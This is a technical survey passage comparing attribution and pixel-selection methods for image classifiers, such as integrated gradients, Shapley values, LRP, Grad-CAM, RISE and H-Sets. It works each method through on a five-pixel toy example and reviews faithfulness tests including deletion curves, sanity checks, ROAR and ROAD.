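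Two of their examples show how little the positions of the selected pixels can reveal. For a picture of a home theatre, ConvNeXt and EVA had very similar pixel sets, but one ConvNeXt network classified the picture as "television" while EVA classified it as "home theater". For a grey fox that the best networks all classified as a hyena, the sets covered the middle and rear of the body but left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip would have let a person identify the fox. The tail's absence does not prove that the networks didn't use it, since ReX looks for pixels that support the label "hyena", and the tail may have been evidence against that label.

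The two studies found opposite results for misclassified pictures. Carter and colleagues found that these pictures had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, at every confidence threshold they tried and on distorted pictures. In the 2025 comparison, misclassified pictures had larger sets for all 15 networks. After adjusting for differences between the networks, Kelly and colleagues estimate that the sets were larger by 2.6% of the picture's area.

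The two studies may have reached opposite results because they used different pictures. Carter and colleagues compared only pictures that the network classified with at least the threshold confidence, so their misclassified pictures were confident mistakes. Kelly and colleagues included hesitant mistakes, where a second class is nearly as probable and more pixels may be necessary to keep the first class ahead. They propose using the size of a set as a warning sign that a classification might be wrong. Because the results conflict, one would first have to find out, for each network and search method, whether mistakes come with larger or smaller sets.

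### When a faithful explanation looks like nonsense

Carter and colleagues also conclude that some explanation methods will hide a network's reliance on scattered pixels, because these methods favour results that match people's ideas of how a classifier should work, such as compact regions on the object. An accurate explanation of such a network would have to show the scattered pixels, even if it looked useless.

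The conclusion holds even though the study does not prove that its networks rely on such pixels in full pictures. An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect to see, and faithful if it matches what the network does. The 51 pixels faithfully show what is enough for one particular ResNet18 when everything else is masked, but they may not be what that network used in the full picture. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" when it conveys a different kind of information from what people expect, as happens when a reader takes a sufficient set of pixels for a list of the features in use.

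The cancer classifier that relied on rulers shows the risk of trusting an explanation because it looks plausible. A method that prefers compact regions near the centre might highlight the suspicious patch of skin, which a dermatologist would find convincing, while one that selected a line of pixels along the ruler might seem broken. Erasing the ruler from the image and running the classifier again would show which method was right.

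## How saliency maps and attributions differ from pixel selection

Different attribution methods produce heat maps that look much alike, but they measure different things. The five-pixel picture with every pixel at 1, where f = x1 + x2 − x1x2 + x3x4 = 2, shows how much their results can differ. Some of the methods need the score for grey pixels, so the formula now applies to any brightness between 0 and 1.

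### Gradient saliency

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on a class score. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows its influence. A convolutional network is not linear, but close to a given picture I₀ its score S_c behaves almost like a linear formula, whose weights are the gradient:

w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀

In a colour picture, each pixel has three of these weights, one per colour. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's saliency. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

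The saliency map shows which pixels would change the score fastest if their values changed slightly. In the five-pixel picture, the derivatives are 1 − x2, 1 − x1, x4, x3 and 0, which gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Setting one pixel at a time to 0 lowers f by the same amounts, because f is linear in each pixel when the others stay fixed.

In a real network, the gradient for an input and the effect of removing that input can differ greatly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

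SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the picture with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while dropping the signs before averaging gives a result that is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

For noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the signed average in the five-pixel picture is still 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, while the unsigned average is about 0.16, 0.16, 1, 1, 0. Noise in x2 gives x1 a small effect that is positive in some copies and negative in others, so the effects cancel out unless their signs are dropped. Unlike the plain gradient, the unsigned average therefore distinguishes x1 and x2 from x5.

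### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients to avoid zeros in flat regions. The method adds up the gradients along the way from the baseline picture x′ to the real picture x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Integrated gradients assigns each pixel a share of the change in output between the baseline x′ and the picture x. The shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough in practice to approximate them.

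As the image goes from black to white, all five pixels have the same brightness α. The derivative for x1 is 1 − α, which averages ½. It falls from 1 to 0, so x1 has most of its effect early, while x2 is still dark. The derivative for x3 is α, which also averages ½. It rises from 0 to 1, so x3 has most of its effect late, when x4 is already bright. The attributions for x1 to x5 are ½, ½, ½, ½ and 0.

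The shares depend on the baseline. If x3 is already 1 in the baseline, x3 gets 0 and x4 gets the full point. Sarpong and Commey work through the same case for a product of two inputs and argue that both answers are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline.

The shares also depend on how the network scores grey pixels, even if every real picture is black and white. If we replace the first part of f with x1 + x2(1 − x1)², the score stays the same on all 32 pictures, but x1's share becomes ⅔ and x2's becomes ⅓.

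### Shapley values

The Shapley value of a pixel is the average amount it adds to the output when the pixels appear one by one in random order. If v(S) is the output with only the pixels in S visible and d is the number of pixels, then

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S without pixel i. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the pixels in S appear before i.

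In the five-pixel picture, x1 adds 1 if it appears before x2, which happens in half of the 120 possible orders. x3 adds 1 if it appears after x4, which also happens in half of them. The Shapley values are again ½ for x1 to x4 and 0 for x5. The altered formula for grey pixels would give the same values, because Shapley values with a black baseline use only the 32 black-and-white pictures.

Sarpong and Commey list four conditions that only Shapley values meet:

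- The values add up to the output of the full set, measured from the output of the empty one.
- Two pixels that always add the same amount get the same value.
- A pixel that never adds anything gets 0.
- For a weighted sum of two models, each pixel's value is the same weighted sum of its values for the two.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have similar properties, but they can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) with x1 = 1, x2 = 3 and a baseline of 0. Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients attribute the full output of 1 to x1. Shapley values attribute ½ to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

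For a photograph, even a single random order takes one run of the network per pixel. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear formula to masked pictures, as LIME does, but weights the pictures differently. With five pixels, each picture with one or four visible pixels has a weight of 1/5, and each picture with two or three has a weight of 1/15. The formula must match the empty and full pictures exactly. When it is fitted to all possible masks with these weights, its coefficients equal the Shapley values.

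### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. In its simplest form, each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj] · R_j

Here w_ij is the weight from input i to unit j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the output. The map shows how relevance passes back from the output through this network's units.

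The answer can therefore depend on how a network is built, as well as on what it computes. Suppose two networks both compute x3x4 as max(0, x3 + x4 − 1), which is correct for black and white pixels. For the first part of f, the first network uses 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and the second uses x1 + x2 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). These expressions are equal for every brightness, but LRP gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 for the first network and ½, ½, ½, ½, 0 for the second. In the first network, the hidden unit that takes x1 and x2 is inactive, so it passes nothing back to them.

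An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) criticise LRP for lacking this property. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP can have it with standard rules on particular types of network. The calculation above gave no relevance to the constant 1 inside each unit. If constants also receive a share, both networks get the same attributions (0, 0, 1, 1, 0).

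Implementation invariance is desirable for explaining the function from pixels to scores. It is less clearly desirable for explaining how a particular network computes that function, since networks that compute the same function can do so in different ways. But LRP can also assign relevance to pixels that don't affect the score. Some of its rules amplify positive contributions, so if a network adds x5 in one unit and subtracts it in another, the two contributions may not cancel in the attribution.

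### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation maps use the network's last feature maps instead of its pixels. The original method requires a network that averages each feature map A^k to a single number and then multiplies it by a weight w_k for the class. The heat map at row i and column j is Σ_k w_k A^k_ij, and its average over all locations is the class score, apart from any constant. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks by using average gradients as weights:

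α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂f_c/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

where Z is the number of locations in a map. Grad-CAM shows where the features that support the class, on average over the picture, are active.

The five-pixel formula has no feature maps, so this example uses a network with one map and two locations. The left value is 2, the right value is 1, and the class score is (3 × right) − left, which equals 1. The gradients are −1 on the left and 3 on the right, with an average of 1. Grad-CAM multiplies each value by this average, giving 2 on the left and 1 on the right, even though the left location lowers the score by 2 and the right one raises it by 3. A later version, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient and gives −2 and 3.

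The error can occur in VGG, whose first fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, but not in the networks that class activation maps were designed for, because their gradient is the same at every location.

Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. VGG16's last convolutional layer outputs 14 by 14 maps, so each value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels when the heat map is enlarged to the size of the image. No threshold on such a map can separate a whisker from the grass beside it in the same block.

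### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined a pixel's importance as the average score over random masks M that keep it:

S(i) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(i) = 1]

where I ⊙ M is the picture I with the hidden pixels set to black. In practice, RISE draws small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarges them smoothly and shifts them at random. This avoids sharp edges and needs fewer samples than masking every pixel independently. The method only needs the network's outputs, so it works on any type of network.

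If every pixel of the five-pixel picture has an even chance of being kept, RISE gives 1.25 for x1 to x4 and 1 for x5. The ignored pixel, x5, gets 1 because that is the average score over all masks. A pixel can therefore have a value above zero without affecting the score. If we subtract the average score over the masks that hide the pixel, the values become ½, ½, ½, ½, 0.

The share of pixels the masks keep can also change the ranking. If each pixel has a 10% chance of being kept, x1 and x2 each score 1.01, while x3 and x4 each score only 0.29 because they are rarely kept together. At 90%, x3 and x4 score higher than x1 and x2, 1.89 against 1.81, because x1 and x2 can usually substitute for each other. The pixel x5 scores 0.2 at 10% and 1.8 at 90%.

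RISE produces a separate map for each class, which can help explain a mistake. ResNet50 detected a cow in a picture of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

### The results side by side

The table shows each method's result for the five-pixel picture, with a black baseline where one is necessary.

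| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Effect of a very small change |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | Share of the change from black to the picture |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | Average addition in random order |
| LRP, first part as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Credit passed back through the units |
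| LRP, first part as x1 + x2 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | Credit passed back through the units |
| RISE, half the pixels kept | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | Average score when the pixel is visible |
| Minimal sufficient set {1,3,4} | yes | no | yes | yes | no | Enough for the decision |
| Minimal sufficient set {2,3,4} | no | yes | yes | yes | no | Enough for the decision |

The gradient misses x1 and x2 because it is computed only at the original picture, where each makes the other redundant. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and RISE also use pictures in which x1 or x2 is dark or missing, so they assign some importance to both.

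None of the single attributions shows how the pixels work together. Both x1 and x3 get ½, but x1 is replaceable and x3 is not. The two minimal sufficient sets show this difference, since x3 appears in both and x1 in only one.

### Cutting a heat map into a selection

Suppose someone selects the three pixels with the highest integrated gradients or Shapley values. Four pixels tie for the highest value. If the program breaks ties by pixel number, it selects {1,2,3}, for which f is only 1, so the classifier no longer detects an object. The set {1,3,4} has the same total attribution, 1.5, but keeps f at 2. Completeness guarantees the sum of the attributions over all pixels, but the attributions of a subset need not add up to the classifier's score for that subset.

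Breaking the ties differently does not solve the problem. If we multiply the first part of f by 1.2 and require a score of 2.2 for "object", the Shapley values are 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The top three pixels are now always x1, x2 and either x3 or x4, which together score only 1.2. The set {1,3,4} still reaches 2.2, but it is never the top three, however ties are broken. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show more generally that the conditions behind Shapley values do not by themselves make them suitable for choosing a subset.

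Simonyan and colleagues used thresholds on their saliency maps to outline objects. They took the colours of the most salient 5% of pixels as typical of the object and the colours of the least salient 30% as typical of the background. A separate program, GraphCut, then used these colours to divide the picture into object and background, and they kept the largest connected piece of the object. They added the colour step because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

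In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per picture, compared with 29.9% for the winner. It learned only from class labels, without boxes drawn around objects. But because the outline depends on which areas have similar colours, it is evidence of where the object is but not of which pixels the network needs.

A fixed percentage also sets the size of the selection in advance. The top 5% of a VGG picture is about 2,500 pixels, whether the network needs a hundred pixels for its decision or half the picture. Someone who wants a sufficient set can instead add pixels in order of rank until the network returns the original class, as ReX does, and then try removing each one to discard unnecessary pixels.

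### What a selection hides

Suppose each pixel is 0 or 1, the classifier's score is 10x1 + x2, and the decision requires a score of 11. The only sufficient set of pixels is {1,2}. Listing the two pixels doesn't show that x1 contributes far more than x2, whereas attributing 10 to x1 and 1 to x2 does.

A selection can also leave out evidence against the class. For example, suppose the classifier f − x5 detects an object when its score reaches 1. With every pixel at 1, the integrated gradients for x1 to x5 are ½, ½, ½, ½ and −1. The minimal sufficient sets are {1}, {2} and {3,4}, so none contains x5, although removing x5 would double the score. Simonyan and colleagues' gradient saliency map would include x5 but would not show that it counts against the class, because their method discards the gradient's sign.

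The set {1,3,4} alone also does not show that x2 could replace x1, while the attribution ½, ½, ½, ½, 0 at least shows that x2 has some influence. Showing an attribution with several minimal sets would give the reader the weights, the signs and the possible substitutions.

### What attributions cannot reveal about a network

Completeness can make an attribution less informative. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. The result requires a complete and linear method and a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Linearity here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own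 function.

The reason is visible with a single grey pixel. Its brightness is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and we want to know whether making it slightly brighter would raise the score. Here are three possible networks:

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution | Gradient at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rises to 1 at brightness 0.25, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
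| Rises to 1.5 at brightness 0.25, then falls | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −2 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in all three cases, because the score rose by 1 and no other pixel changed. But brightening the pixel raises the score in one network, has no effect in another and lowers it in the third. With many pixels, linearity lets us apply the same argument to each pixel separately. The argument works because a flexible network's behavior near the picture can differ from its behavior between the picture and the baseline.

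Anyone predicting the effect of brightening from the attribution must therefore give the same answer for all three networks. The usual measures of such predictions are sensitivity, the rate of correct answers when the effect exists, and specificity, the rate of correct answers when it doesn't. Always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and tossing a coin gives ½ for each. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

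The theorem limits what one can infer from attributions that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is misleading because integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could still be informative about networks that behave regularly. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested convolutional networks on images, the results were again close to random guessing.

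The gradient is not complete, but it distinguishes the three networks. It gives the correct answer to the question for small enough changes in brightness, but it can fail for larger changes if the score reverses direction just beyond the current brightness.

The theorem does not apply to searches for sufficient sets, because they run the network on the masked picture and check the decision directly rather than infer anything from an attribution. These searches include backward selection, ReX, and optimised masks that someone then checks on the network. The theorem still applies to a selection taken from an integrated-gradients map until someone makes the same check.

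The theorem does not apply to sufficient sets, but a sufficient set still does not answer the question about brightness. If the decision requires a score of 1, the grey pixel is sufficient in all three networks. The set is correct each time, but it only concerns the difference between brightness 0 and 0.5. Finding out what happens at 0.6 requires running the network at 0.6. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it.

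### Interactions between pixels

The attribution ½ for x1 and x3 combines effects that a more detailed calculation can separate. The Harsanyi dividend of a set T is what the set adds beyond all of its smaller parts:

d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S)

where the sum runs over all subsets S of T. In the five-pixel picture, the dividends of {1} and {2} are 1 each, that of {1,2} is −1, that of {3,4} is 1, and all others are 0. The −1 means that x1 and x2 partly duplicate each other, and the 1 for {3,4} means that x3 and x4 achieve something only together. Shapley values divide each dividend equally among its pixels, so x1 gets 1 − ½ and x3 gets 0 + ½.

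The second derivative gives similar information for pairs. It is −1 for x1 and x2, 1 for x3 and x4, and 0 for every other pair. The Hessian is the table of all these second derivatives. An input image for VGG has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, so calculating the full Hessian is impractical.

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, calculate only the parts of the Hessian they need to build a few groups of pixels:

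1. Divide the picture into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.
2. Start from the pixel with the highest integrated gradient within a region.
3. Calculate its second derivatives with all other pixels and add those above a threshold of 0.5 to the group.
4. Repeat the calculation from the newly added pixels until the group reaches a maximum size, 2,000 input values for ImageNet, or no more qualify.
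5. Build up to five groups, starting each in a different region.

Networks with rectified units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore replace the sharp corner of each unit with a smooth curve before calculating the Hessian.

One way to score a group of pixels is to take random subsets of it and measure how strongly the classifier's output changes as all the pixels in a subset brighten together. The absolute value of this change is averaged along the path from the baseline to the picture, and the group's score is the sum of these averages over the subsets.

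In the five-pixel picture, H-Sets would find {3,4}, whose second derivative is 1, but not {1,2}, whose second derivative is −1. It keeps only values above the threshold, so it finds pixels that reinforce each other and misses pixels that can substitute for each other. With the absolute value, it would find both pairs, but the explanation would then need to include the kind of interaction for each pair.

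The scores are also not shares of the output, because they can add up to more than the change in output. For x3x4 alone, the subsets {3}, {4} and {3,4} score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, which sum to 1.71, while the output rises by only 1. This contradicts the statement by Mehrotra and colleagues that the scores of all groups together never exceed the change in output.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on four convolutional networks with 1,000 correctly classified pictures. The table gives the ImageNet results on ROAD, a measure that replaces the highest-ranked pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours and records how much the network's performance falls. Higher scores are better. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, and MoXI reveals patches one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the output most.

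| Network | Integrated gradients | LRP | DeepLIFT | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

H-Sets scored higher than integrated gradients on all four networks. It also scored higher on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. DeepLIFT, which scores single pixels, did better than H-Sets on VGG16 and DenseNet121, so the large gain over integrated gradients on VGG16 doesn't show that a good explanation has to consider groups of pixels.

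The choice of starting pixel also accounts for some of the results. With random starting pixels, the scores on ImageNet fell to 0.30 for VGG16 and 0.17 for ResNet101, which is lower than ResNet101's score with plain integrated gradients. The threshold for the second derivatives hardly mattered. On MobileNetV3, the score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the strength of an interaction barely helps identify which pixels belong in the explanation. Replacing each group with an equal number of pixels around the same starting pixel would show how much the Hessian contributes.

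H-Sets also produces sparser maps, in which fewer pixels have most of the total attribution. On the Gini index, where 1 means that a single pixel has all the attribution, it scored 0.94 to 0.98 on ImageNet, compared with 0.60 to 0.81 for integrated gradients. Most of this sparsity follows from the method's design. Its five groups of 2,000 values cover at most 6.6% of the 150,528 values in a VGG input image, which guarantees an index of at least 0.93.

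Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether Segment Anything makes H-Sets' explanations follow objects even when the network does not. They used DecoyMNIST, in which a patch beside each digit reveals the class, and H-Sets highlighted the patch. H-Sets takes 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet picture on average, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for integrated gradients.

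## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network

Mehrotra and colleagues judged H-Sets by its ROAD score, and other researchers use other scores. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses in a photograph, so researchers can't compare an explanation with a correct one. Instead, they check whether certain changes to the picture or the network have the effects expected if the explanation is faithful.

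### Removing and restoring pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, also introduced the deletion and insertion curves. Deletion replaces the pixels of a picture with a baseline, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each step. Insertion starts with the baseline and restores the pixels in the same order. As Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define them, the two scores are averages over the N steps:

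deletion = (1/N) Σ f(picture without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/N) Σ f(picture with only its top k pixels)

A good ranking should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. In the five-pixel picture with every pixel at 1, no ranking has the best score on both:

| Ranking | f during deletion | Deletion score | f during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2, x4, x5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.2 |
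| x1, x3, x4, x2, x5 | 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 |

The best deletion ranking must start with x3 or x4, because removing either one lowers f immediately. The best insertion ranking must start with x1 or x2, because only these raise f when inserted alone. Both scores also depend on the baseline and on the network's output on masked images.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are similar scores for a selection R. Sarpong and Commey trace them to work by DeYoung and colleagues on text classifiers:

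sufficiency = f(full picture) − f(only R visible)

comprehensiveness = f(full picture) − f(everything except R visible)

Sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high. The set {1,3,4} scores 0 on sufficiency and 1 on comprehensiveness, while {1,2,3} scores 1 and 2, so each set is better on one measure. Scores are only comparable between selections of the same size, because selecting the whole picture gives a perfect result on both measures. The 51-pixel selections that Carter and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 pictures would have excellent sufficiency scores, although they may not be the pixels the network used to classify the full picture.

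Attributions also contain numbers, and a third kind of test checks these. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a version called faithfulness correlation. One replaces many sets of n pixels with the baseline and records each drop in the score. The result is the correlation between these drops and the total attribution of the replaced pixels. Using every possible set in the five-pixel picture gives:

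| Pixels replaced at a time | Gradient (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | Shapley values (½, ½, ½, ½, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 0.61 |

The gradient perfectly predicts the effect of removing single pixels. It fails for sets of three because the largest drops come from removing x1 and x2 together, and the gradient assigns 0 to both. Someone who reports only one set size can make either attribution look better.

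### Overlap with an annotated object

Many papers also compare explanations with outlines or boxes drawn by hand around objects. In the pointing game, an attribution succeeds if its highest value lies inside the box. Intersection over union is the area shared by the selected pixels and the object, divided by the total area they cover.

These measures test agreement with people. A map drawn by the person who outlined the object would score perfectly for every network, including one that ignores the object. The network in the tank story had learned to classify the weather, so a faithful map would highlight the sky and miss the tank. Sarpong and Commey criticise such measures for mixing up plausibility and faithfulness.

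*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* presents the pointing game and two kinds of overlap, alongside tests that remove pixels, as evidence of its method's faithfulness. Overlap with the object is more informative if a separate experiment has already shown that the network depends on the object, for example by showing that its accuracy holds when the background changes.

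### Randomising the network

A faithful explanation should change if the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working backwards, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3 this took 17 stages. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on test pictures, so a map that explains learned relationships should look different from the map of a network trained on the correct labels.

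The experiments used Inception v3 on ImageNet, and a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each rectified unit on the way back, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights became random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also hardly changed. Such maps cannot help anyone find a fault in the network's weights, though they may look convincing.

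Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The two looked strikingly similar. The structure of convolution can explain part of this similarity. In a network that sums the outputs of a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant and only the edges stand out, even when the weights are random.

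The results for integrated gradients were mixed. A bird remained recognisable in the map after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel in an MNIST picture therefore gets 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape is visible in the map of any network. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing both tests, but that result depends on comparing signed values.

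*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that the outcome depends on how one draws the random weights, although Adebayo and colleagues had obtained the same results with two distributions. The 2021 paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, a map may change partly because it is noisier, and a large change is weaker evidence that the original map reflected what the network had learned.

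The tests can rule out a method, but passing them does not show that its maps are correct. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and returned the resulting noise would pass, because it would produce a completely different map for every network.

### Removing pixels and retraining

When accuracy falls after pixels are gone, the network may have lost information or may be reacting to the unusual picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

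1. Rank the pixels in every training and test picture with the method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, between 10% and 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

If a ranking is good, removing the top-ranked pixels should make the accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 and trained five networks for each condition. As controls, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge filter. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from ImageNet and from two smaller collections, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101 (dishes).

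| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

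Removing the pixels that the three basic methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both calculate gradients for 15 noisy copies of the picture, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, was also worse than random.

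With a random 90% of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network's accuracy was 0.5%, while networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.5%. Much of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the pictures being unfamiliar, not from missing information.

But the new network is not the one the method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy does not fall, the result is harder to interpret. In the 80 images from earlier, x5 always equals the label, but the classifier f uses only the other four pixels. Suppose a faithful method ranks the pixels x3, x4, x1, x2, x5. After the first four are removed, a new network can still classify every image correctly from x5. Accuracy stays at 100% until x5 is removed too, so the faithful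 ranking gets the worst possible result.

*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Retraining shifts the test from measuring model-level importance towards measuring data-level importance.

### When the shape of the mask reveals the class

Another problem with ROAR is that the new network can learn from the mask. Rong and colleagues found that when a fixed colour replaces the highly ranked pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures, the mask alone contains almost as much information about the class as the altered picture. Suppose a method ranks exactly the pixels of the animal highest in every photograph. Removing them leaves a grey hole in the shape of a cat or a bird, and the new network can classify the holes. Its accuracy stays high, so the method gets a poor score. A random mask contains no information about the class, which may be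 one reason random removal lowered accuracy so much in ROAR.

Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD ("remove and debias") to stop this leakage by filling the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels instead of a fixed colour. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), the network then can't detect which pixels are missing, so it can't use the mask to predict the class.

ROAD can also run on the original network. It then tests that network rather than a retrained one, but the filled pictures are still unlike those the network was trained on. Mehrotra and colleagues chose ROAD over ROAR to avoid retraining, and over deletion and insertion because those produce artificial pictures. Researchers often run ROAD twice, removing the most relevant pixels first in one run and the least relevant first in the other, and report the difference between the results.

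ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry maps. When the removed pixels are scattered, their neighbours still show roughly what was there, and ROAD even uses the neighbours to fill the gaps. Removing the same number of pixels in one block, as tends to happen with a blurry map, destroys more information. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered attribution maps without using the network or the data, and this often improved the maps' ROAR scores. Such processing cannot add information about the network, so the better scores do not mean that the maps became more faithful. Blurrier maps tended to score better on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on bird photographs, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD.

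*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on CIFAR-10 to test a method called InputIBA. InputIBA scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, but about the same once its maps were smoothed.

### Images with known relevant parts

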